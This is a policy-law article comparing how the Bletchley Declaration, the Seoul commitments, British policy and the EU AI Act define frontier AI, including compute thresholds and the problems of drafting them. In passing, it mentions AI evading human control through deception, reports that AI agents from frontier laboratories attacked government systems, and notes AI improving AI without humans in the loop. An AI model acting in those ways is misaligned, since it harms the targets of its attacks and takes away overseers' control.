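# Frontier AI as a legal category: how statutes and declarations define it

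## What a legal definition of frontier AI must do

"Frontier AI" is the policy term for the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time. It entered law and diplomacy in 2023, as governments began to plan special duties for the few companies that build the most advanced models. Three texts have shaped its use: the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a British summit in November 2023; the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024; and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025. The EU's term for its top class is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short, and California's is "frontier model". The two classes overlap, but some models could belong to one and not the other.

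Ordinary policy writing can use the word "frontier" loosely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models and lists eight examples from March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Adding a ninth model to that list would not have changed anyone's legal position.

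In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without a way to tell which products belong to it. If a law leaves "frontier model" undefined, cautious companies will spend money on duties they do not have, while others will miss duties they do have and face penalties. The public is also worse off, because there is more litigation over the law's scope and less protection against the risks that prompted it.

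Courts can also strike down a rule for being unclear. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) traces this in Europe to the principle of legal certainty, citing a 2009 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that people must be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". The American counterpart is the vagueness doctrine. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Clarity also matters to companies in practice. Shortly before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on which models the rules cover. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen presented these as a source of "legal certainty" for start-ups and major developers alike, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of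 general purpose AI models*.

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, suggests that some laws need no definition of the technology because they can address discrimination or unsafe products directly, whatever tool is behind them. This approach works for rules that apply once harm has happened, but it works badly for frontier AI, where most proposals would have developers assess a model before it hurts anyone. The law therefore has to identify those developers by something other than the harm.

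### Foundation models and training compute

Nearly every definition in this field starts from the foundation model, an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks, such as the language model underneath a chatbot. Researchers at Stanford coined the term in 2021. The EU similarly defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and Bommasani and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms.

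*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes how developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, they tune it to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding. Both stages adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

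Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. It is a count, like kilometres driven, and not a speed. Developers can estimate it from two numbers that they choose before training begins:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running the model forwards on one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

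The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP above which EU law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, but less than two-fifths of the 10^26 FLOP that California requires. The same model is therefore presumed to be in the top class under EU law but falls outside it under California law.

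The formula is a rule of thumb. Kaplan and colleagues left out some smaller terms, and if D counts only pre-training tokens, the result covers only pre-training compute. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, the convention is to count the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does. This choice can determine whether a model meets a legal threshold. For a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens, counting the active parameters gives an estimate of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under both thresholds and approximates the computation performed. Counting all the parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over both thresholds but far exceeds the computation performed.

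### Five tests

Drafters have defined frontier AI by five tests, alone or in combination: generality, capability relative to the best models, dangerous capability, training compute or cost, and the developer's size.

A test of generality limits the law to models that can do many kinds of task, but it is hard to say how many. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, suggests treating training data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A crawl of the web would qualify, and weather records would not. The researchers did not find this fully satisfying. The European Commission's guidelines use a simpler test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than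 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, unless it is specialised, for instance in transcription or weather forecasting.

Most people use "frontier" as a relative term for models that are among the best there are. EU lawmakers expressed this idea as "high-impact capabilities", which the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer a looser test that includes any model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, in general-purpose or specialised domains, and deliberately sets no figure for parameters or compute. A relative test keeps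 pace with the technology, but its threshold depends on other companies' progress, which can produce odd results. Brundage and colleagues note that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope of their own definition, because last year's best model would be almost as good as today's and only a handful of others could match it.

Under a test of dangerous capability, a model qualifies if it can do certain kinds of serious harm or help someone do them, regardless of its rank. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model qualified under the order even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

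A compute threshold replaces these judgements with a number. A cost threshold can do the same. The final text of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. The two conditions were nearly equivalent at the time, as Anderljung and colleagues had estimated the 2023 cost of 10^26 FLOP at close to or above $100 million.

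The remaining test applies to the company instead of the model. SB 53 places some of its duties only on large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This spares start-ups those duties, but Miranda Bogen, who wrote the chapter on SB 53 in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, warns that it may also leave a gap if a small organisation builds a high-risk model.

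### Target and proxy

Dangerous capability is the only one of these tests that describes what lawmakers mostly worry about. Compute, cost, revenue and benchmark rank are proxies that drafters can measure and that tend to accompany dangerous capability. Bullock and colleagues call compute a proxy for a proxy, since more compute tends to bring more capability, which tends to bring more risk. Either link can fail. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to aim at it. A developer that wants to stay outside a law could plan its training run to end just below the compute threshold.

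Laws still use proxies despite these objections because what the proxies stand in for is hard to observe. Some duties have to begin before training, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to tell that early whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. A developer does, however, know its compute budget in advance. Companies can also predict more easily whether a rule will cover them if it uses an imperfect proxy than if it uses a direct test. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason why thresholds of compute, revenue and spending are more common in regulation.

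A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. Schuett ties over-inclusion to the principle of proportionality, under which EU law may go no further than its objectives require, and under-inclusion to effectiveness. A compute threshold is over-inclusive when it covers a model that took a lot of compute to train but has no dangerous ability, and under-inclusive when it misses a dangerous model trained with less.

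QwQ-32B, a model from early 2025 that is on that year's Californian list, has about 32 billion parameters. By the formula, its pre-training would have needed about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times as many as Meta used for the largest Llama 3. So if "frontier" means what Bommasani and colleagues meant by it, a 10^26 threshold almost certainly misses a frontier model. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the law. A legislature worried about catastrophe would call the threshold under-inclusive only if the model could help to cause one.

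Tests of generality can also miss dangerous models, because a model trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one field but score poorly on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues accept that their definition leaves such systems out, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk. No threshold avoids both missing dangerous models and burdening harmless ones. Lowering a compute threshold reduces the first error but increases the second, and people disagree about which they would rather accept.

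### Danger or rank

Anderljung and colleagues based their definition on the risk they wanted to regulate. They defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" grave enough to put public safety at severe risk. The word "foundation" excludes narrow models, even lethal ones. A program that searches for toxic compounds would not count, on the reasoning that its harms are foreseeable and more targeted rules suit it better, but a foundation model that someone could fine-tune for the same purpose would. The word "could" includes models that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous, because many of the practices the paper proposes have to start before then. In 2023 they did not think any deployed model had reached this threshold, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

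"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" concedes that its definition is too imprecise for regulation, and an appendix considers ways to sharpen it. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, though the list might grow until it overburdened developers. A law could cover every foundation model trained with more than, say, 10^26 FLOP, perhaps with a threshold that falls by formula as algorithms improve. Or regulators could exclude any model that they expect to perform worse than one they already know to lack dangerous capabilities. But a new model may have less compute and better data, and it is unclear in advance which difference will matter. The paper finds none of these options satisfactory. Because any definition would probably cover too much, it calls for clear exemptions so that small and academic developers can be certain that the rules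 do not apply to them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines frontier models by how they rank against other models. The Forum is a non-profit established in 2023 and funded by its member firms' fees. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either a range of ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The 12-month period is deliberately generous, so a company whose newest model trails the current leader can still qualify if it outperforms those older models. This gives the Forum a wider membership than a strict reading of "state of the art" would.

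Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model called Heron today. It scores slightly lower on every benchmark and hazard test than a rival that has been in wide use for fourteen months. With their safeguards removed, both models can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Heron is clearly a frontier model under Anderljung and colleagues' definition, but not under the Frontier Model Forum's, because it doesn't outperform a model that is more than a year old.

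In a different scenario, Heron beats the older rival on every general benchmark, but thorough testing establishes that neither model gives meaningful help with weapons or cyberattacks, or can evade control. The Forum's definition covers Heron. The danger-based definition would have covered it before the tests, when it was still possible that Heron had such abilities, but arguably does not afterward.

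Defining frontier AI by a model's rank has some merit even where the concern is safety. A year of wide deployment gives defenders time to learn what a class of model can do, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that models may leave the category as society's defences improve. But the Forum wrote its definition to decide who may join, and it would work badly as a statute on catastrophic harm. The first Heron, for example, would stop being regulated just when a dangerous ability had become common.

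### What drafters have to settle

Drafters must first decide who will define frontier AI. According to Bullock and colleagues, a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and faces fewer kinds of legal challenge, while an agency can draw on specialists and revise its definition faster. Many regimes put a broad definition in the statute and a detailed one in regulations, though American courts have recently tightened the limits on agency power.

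Legislators must also choose which elements to use in the definition. Compute offers the most certainty because it can be measured and verified, and developers can estimate it before the training run. Parameter count and dataset size have the same advantages but track performance less closely, so they work better as back-ups. A capability test remains useful as algorithms become more efficient, but regulators must wait until the model exists and then rely on benchmarks, which are notoriously hard to design for general-purpose models. A risk-based definition could, in theory, exempt a highly capable model that is demonstrably safe, but risk is even harder to measure than capability.

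Bullock and colleagues also consider defining frontier AI partly by what regulators already know. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical is "new" if it is not on a government list of substances already manufactured in the country, and its maker then needs permission. A law could treat unfamiliar AI models the same way and drop each one from the category once regulators understood it. This fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" better than any numerical threshold does, though someone would still have to decide when a model had become familiar. They consider deployment context, such as the number of users or whether only the military will have the model, a helpful supplement but usually not enough on its own.

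How a definition combines its elements can matter as much as the elements themselves. In May 2024, the text of SB 1047 covered a model if it exceeded 10^26 operations *or* had enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model of that size. The alternative test reduced the risk of under-inclusion because it would still cover later, more efficient models. The final text dropped that test and required 10^26 operations *and* a cost above $100 million. This reduced the risk of over-inclusion because, as computing became cheaper, models that exceeded the compute threshold but cost less than $100 million would fall outside the definition.

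Any numerical threshold also needs a means of revision. Bullock and colleagues cite the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercially available machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming the country's computer industry. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Bommasani and colleagues advised California that lawmakers should provide for replacing the metric as well as changing the number, and such a provision would have helped in this case.

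## Frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration and in British usage

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 set no threshold for frontier AI, which avoided the problem of thresholds becoming outdated. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government as host, they wrote that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI and explained the word in one sentence. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the text, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

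The Bletchley Declaration's definition starts with general-purpose AI models, among them foundation models, that are "highly capable" and able to do "a wide variety of tasks". It then adds, between dashes, "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It ends with a comparison after the second dash, "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

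### Clause by clause

The definition gives no measure for "highly capable", and the phrase probably adds nothing, since a model that matches the best is bound to be highly capable. "General-purpose" and "a wide variety of tasks" together form a test of generality. Foundation models are only an example, so a general-purpose system built another way could also count, whereas Anderljung and colleagues limited their definition to foundation models.

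Under this wording, a general-purpose model can be frontier AI without being dangerous, because the definition covers only how broad the model is and how it ranks against others. Narrow AI, by contrast, has to be capable of harm. After the definition, the signatories mention cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation and warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The Bletchley Declaration does not explain what narrow AI has to be "relevant" to. Presumably it means the risks on the summit's agenda, which would include a tool for designing pathogens and exclude one for scoring loan applications, although a loan-scoring tool can also do harm. The declaration also does not specify how many models count as the "most advanced models", or whether a new model has to match them in everything or only in one field. People could reasonably disagree about whether a model that led the world at writing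 software but was mediocre at everything else would qualify.

Most of the sentence came from the summit's host, the UK government. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published a week before the summit, had already defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. This definition left out narrow AI, and the PDF edition, *Frontier AI*, adds a note that the paper does not cover powerful narrow systems.

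Narrow AI was still on the summit's agenda. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the organisers were interested in the most dangerous capabilities of AI, which they expected to find at the frontier of general-purpose AI and "in some cases" in specific narrow AI. British officials therefore treated dangerous narrow systems separately from frontier AI, whereas the Declaration included them in its definition of frontier AI. The words between the dashes in that definition look like an addition, because the sentence without them is very nearly the British definition.

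### Which day is "today"?

"Today's most advanced models" could mean the best models of November 2023 or the best models at the time of reading. The largest Llama 3 model is a good test case. Meta released its parameters for anyone to download in July 2024 and reported that on many tasks it performed about as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the summit.

If "today" means November 2023, the largest Llama 3 model will always count as frontier AI, and so will every later model of similar ability, however cheap or ordinary. The class can only grow, and within a few years it includes a large share of the general-purpose models in use. If "today" means the date on which the definition is applied, the same model was at or near the frontier when Meta released it and stopped qualifying as stronger models appeared, though the model itself had not changed.

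The literal words favour the fixed reading, since "today" in a dated document normally means the document's date. But the context suggests that the category was meant to change over time. The Declaration's signatories planned to keep their understanding of the risks current "as capabilities continue to increase" and to hold further summits, which would be odd if the category were tied to GPT-4. British officials also wrote as if the contents of the class would change. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a UK government paper marked as not being government policy, says that "as of October 2023" the definition mainly covered foundation models consisting of very large transformer neural networks. That qualification would be unnecessary if the date were already part of the definition.

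The Declaration's text does not settle whether "today" is fixed at the Declaration's date or moves forward with time, but the second is the better reading. In a 2009 dispute over navigation on the San Juan River, the International Court of Justice presumed that states that put generic terms into a treaty of long or unlimited duration intend the meaning of those terms to evolve. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the reasoning fits it well. New Zealand's accession also supports this reading, because it would be strange for a government joining in October 2024 to use "today" to mean a day almost a year earlier.

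The phrase "match or exceed" would still give a regulator trouble, because taken strictly it excludes any model even slightly worse than the best. The British officials who drafted it evidently accepted near-equals. Their discussion paper gave the models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, although by most comparisons GPT-4 was then ahead of the other two. But they never said how close a model had to be. The Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule and the one-year margin that Brundage and colleagues propose are both attempts to set that limit. The AI Act's test of high-impact capabilities relies on a similar comparison, which does have legal consequences.

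### Does narrow AI have to match the best?

The second ambiguity is grammatical. The requirement to match or exceed the most advanced models may apply only to general-purpose models, in which case a narrow system qualifies if it is relevant and could cause harm, whatever its level of capability. Or it may apply to narrow AI as well, in which case a narrow system that could cause harm must also meet that requirement.

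The punctuation supports the first of these, because a pair of dashes usually marks an aside, and the words after it continue the main sentence. The summit introduction also supports it, since it includes narrow AI because of its possible dangers, without comparing its capabilities with those of other models. Yet about three months later, the UK government included such a comparison in its own definition. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to a consultation, defines "highly capable narrow AI" as foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, for example in biology, at a level that equals or surpasses the most advanced models.

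If narrow systems must pass the comparison, it is unclear what to compare them with. A model trained only on genetic sequences cannot draft a contract, so comparing it with a chatbot across all tasks would exclude every narrow system and make adding them pointless. A comparison on the narrow task alone would have been easy to pass in 2023, when specialised tools were far better than chatbots at designing proteins, but would get harder as general-purpose models improved at biology. Comparing a narrow system with others of the same kind makes the most sense, but the signatories did not write that.

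Suppose a research group has a biology model that can suggest changes to make a virus spread more easily. It was the best of its kind in November 2023, but newer models have since overtaken it. The table below shows whether it and the largest Llama 3 model count as frontier AI in December 2026 under each combination of readings, assuming the biology model is compared with other biology models.

| Meaning of "today" | Comparison applies to | Largest Llama 3 model | Biology model |
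|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | General-purpose models only | Frontier AI | Frontier AI |
| November 2023 | Narrow AI too | Frontier AI | Frontier AI |
| The date of reading | General-purpose models only | Not frontier AI | Frontier AI |
| The date of reading | Narrow AI too | Not frontier AI | Not frontier AI |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. The biology model can do exactly what it could do in 2023, and it leaves the category only because someone built a better one. The third row seems closest to what the signatories wanted, since they justified including narrow AI by its potential harm rather than its rank. But it has no lower limit, so it would stretch "frontier AI" to cover a narrow tool that gave only slight help with something harmful.

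### Why a text without a number was enough

Governments could sign without settling any of this because the declaration gave no regulator the job of deciding whether a model was frontier AI and set no penalty for a company that judged wrongly. The signatories resolved to cooperate, agreed to support a scientific network and encouraged companies to be open about their plans. The closest they came to an obligation on industry was a statement that developers of frontier AI capabilities bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing, evaluations and other measures.

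The Declaration also let signatories make "classifications and categorisations of risk" to suit their national circumstances and legal frameworks, and acknowledged that their approaches might differ, as they already did. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act and later settled on 10^25. Governments could accept the phrase "today's most advanced models" without giving anything up, whereas a common number would have required the US or the EU to give way and China to accept a threshold that others had set for its companies.

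This was a reasonable compromise for a political statement. In his *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, welcomed the declaration as an international consensus that frontier systems carry significant risks, and agreed with its emphasis on developers' responsibility. Such a consensus can tolerate a vague boundary, but a regulator trying to fine a company under the same sentence would first have to establish what date "today" refers to.

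### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The definition came closer to practical use at the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would stay within those limits.

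A footnote defines frontier AI for this purpose as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced models". The definition drops the word "today's", which makes it much more natural to read the threshold as moving as models advance. It also drops narrow AI, so the biology model is outside on any reading. It adds "systems", so a product built around a model, with tools and other software, can count in its own right.

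A company comes under the Seoul commitments by signing them, so the definition only has to determine which of its models are covered. In the best-known dispute, PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, coordinated a cross-party letter in which over 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing details of the safety tests. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. Whether the model was covered was hardly in question. The two sides disagreed about what Google had promised and when it was due, and no authority could decide the matter.

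The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, issued at the Paris summit in February 2025, dropped the word "frontier" and did not set the most advanced models apart. It covered access, energy, work and AI in the public interest. It also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. Britain and the United States did not sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

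The leaders' declaration from New Delhi, in February 2026, has no frontier category either. It is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its passage on security and trust covers AI in general. The word "frontier" still appears in a separate set of voluntary commitments, in which AI companies agreed to share insights into how people use their products and to improve testing in more languages. There it describes the companies that signed and has little to do with dangerous capability.

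### British policy after Bletchley

Britain has kept the term "frontier AI" without giving it legal force. In September 2023 the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and two months later it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). They wanted it to concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the risks that AISI studied but did not change which models it could test, because no law had ever specified them.

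Ministers used terms other than "frontier AI" when they promised legislation. In the February 2024 consultation response, the Conservative UK government made a case for "targeted, binding requirements" at some future date on developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI models", which was how frontier AI had been defined in 2023. Labour won the election that July, and the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, promised requirements for those developing "the most powerful" AI models. This phrase is less definite because it leaves out "general-purpose" and because "powerful" might refer to ability, training compute or the scale at which people use a model. The government never introduced a bill that would have clarified which it meant.

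Pressure for rules on frontier models grew in the autumn of 2026. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), the journalist Evie Breese links it to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI companies were not acting responsibly, and to reports that AI agents from American laboratories had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Some politicians wanted to go much further. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control, so a ban on it would not define the best models of the day. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

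In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models or halt their deployment. Twelve days later, Burnham told another parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety among the G20 countries in November 2027. The government has set no timetable for domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

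In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. The head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, had just urged developers to give independent researchers access to such models before release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds thought a British law could do little to slow development, which happens mostly in the United States and China, and might leave British users without access to the resulting models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. The difference gives Reynolds some support, but Britain had no frontier AI statute, so other causes must explain at least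 part of the delay there.

### Working without a definition

No British statute defines frontier AI, so AISI tests only the models that developers let it test. AISI can examine a new kind of system without waiting for Parliament to amend a definition, and it never has to argue with a company over whether a model is advanced enough. But a company can refuse. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

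Official language has also become loose. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office describes frontier AI both as something the government will "put to work" finding weaknesses in its own computer systems and as a source of increasingly serious danger. The same press release refers to "increasingly powerful AI", "the latest generation of advanced AI models" and "the world's most powerful AI systems" without indicating whether these are the same thing. The committee's MPs distinguish frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes, which is true of almost any chatbot, but a few lines later they use "frontier" for only the few most capable models.

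This is harmless in a press release but confusing when a minister makes a statement about the law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in the autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual type there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits from the owners, which is different from a prohibition on training. The problem is also not specific to frontier models, since a small, weak model trained on the same books would raise it too.

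Parliament may also regulate AI developers through cyber security law. In September 2026, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the protection of essential services. The amendment is meant to help establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, in an opinion article critical of the amendment, says its effect would be much wider. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests, and the law could cover a developer as a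 critical supplier because an energy company or data centre uses its model.

If Smith is right, Britain would be selecting models by where people use them. An old open-weight model in a power company's control room could be in scope, while the most capable model in the world could be out of scope if no essential service relied on it. That might suit a law meant to keep essential services running. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records a different concern, which the chair of the business committee put to Burnham in November, that companies have begun to use AI to improve AI without humans in the loop. Selecting models by where people use them would be a poor fit for that concern, because a developer could do this before any outside customer had used the model.

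In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Nations can endorse this principle without defining frontier AI, because it applies to all AI. Officials would need a definition to turn it into duties, however. The proposed Manchester Compact includes incident reporting and independent evaluation of risks, so someone would have to decide which developers must report and whose models need evaluating.

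### "Frontier" and present harms

The term "frontier AI" had critics before the summit began. On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter to the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit focused on remote risks from "frontier" systems and shut out people already affected by AI, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm or loan applicants unfairly profiled by one. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. In a 2024 article, *The harms of terminology*, Gina Helfrich argued for abandoning the term, partly because of its colonial associations and partly because it feeds hype about the companies' products.

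Defenders of the Bletchley text can point out that, before defining frontier AI, the signatories list fairness, bias, privacy and the protection of human rights among the issues that need attention, call all of them "critically important" and affirm the urgency of dealing with them. The frontier passage adds to these concerns. Defenders can also reply that extra duties for a few frontier developers do not reduce anyone else's duties. An employer's sifting software may be a simple statistical model that no sensible definition of the frontier would include, but British law on data protection, equality and consumer rights already applies to businesses that use such tools, as Business Quarter notes.

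The reply is convincing about the scope of laws but less so about attention, which was the critics' main complaint. Ministers and officials have limited time, and AISI did drop bias as a subject in 2025. Still, the British record does not show frontier rules displacing rules on present harms. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for comprehensive AI legislation with obligations proportionate to each system's risks, and the government responded by stressing the role of existing regulators. The government has been just as reluctant to legislate for frontier models.

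The contrast between present harm and frontier AI has also weakened since 2023. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm, such as a false intelligence report, produced with AI, that could have led to warfare. The agents that attacked government systems in three countries came from frontier laboratories. A definition of frontier AI would now cover some of the present harms that critics in 2023 feared it would push aside, though it would still not help workers dismissed by an algorithm.

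## The EU category: general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its nearest equivalent to frontier AI, whereas Britain attaches no legal duties to the frontier AI label. The provider, usually the company that developed the model and supplies it in the EU under its own name, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

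Several provisions of the Act determine whether a model belongs to the class. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model, Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities, and Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. Article 51 sets the conditions for classifying a model, and Article 52 sets the procedure.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this chain. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has no insertions or deletions in the three definitions. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, marks no amendment to the conditions for classification. The Omnibus postponed many of the rules on high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, as the National Law Review points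 out.

### The lower gate

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. How the provider puts the model on the market does not matter. The definition includes models trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, but a model trained in some other way could also qualify. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

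This definition does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on training compute instead. A model meets their criterion if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines single out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than any other type of output.

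The figure of 10^23 goes back to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Recital 98 treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. By the 6ND formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

D ≈ 10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

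That is slightly more than Meta used for the largest Llama 3. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its consultation. It raised the threshold because academic groups and non-profits had trained its examples below 10^23 FLOP purely for research, and it did not think these represented the models the Act should cover.

The guidelines also give examples of specialised models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that can only transcribe speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose. It takes the same view of models that only read text aloud, increase the resolution of images, fill in missing parts of pictures, generate music or produce sound effects. Models for chess, video games or weather do not meet the criterion if they cannot generate language or turn text into images or video.

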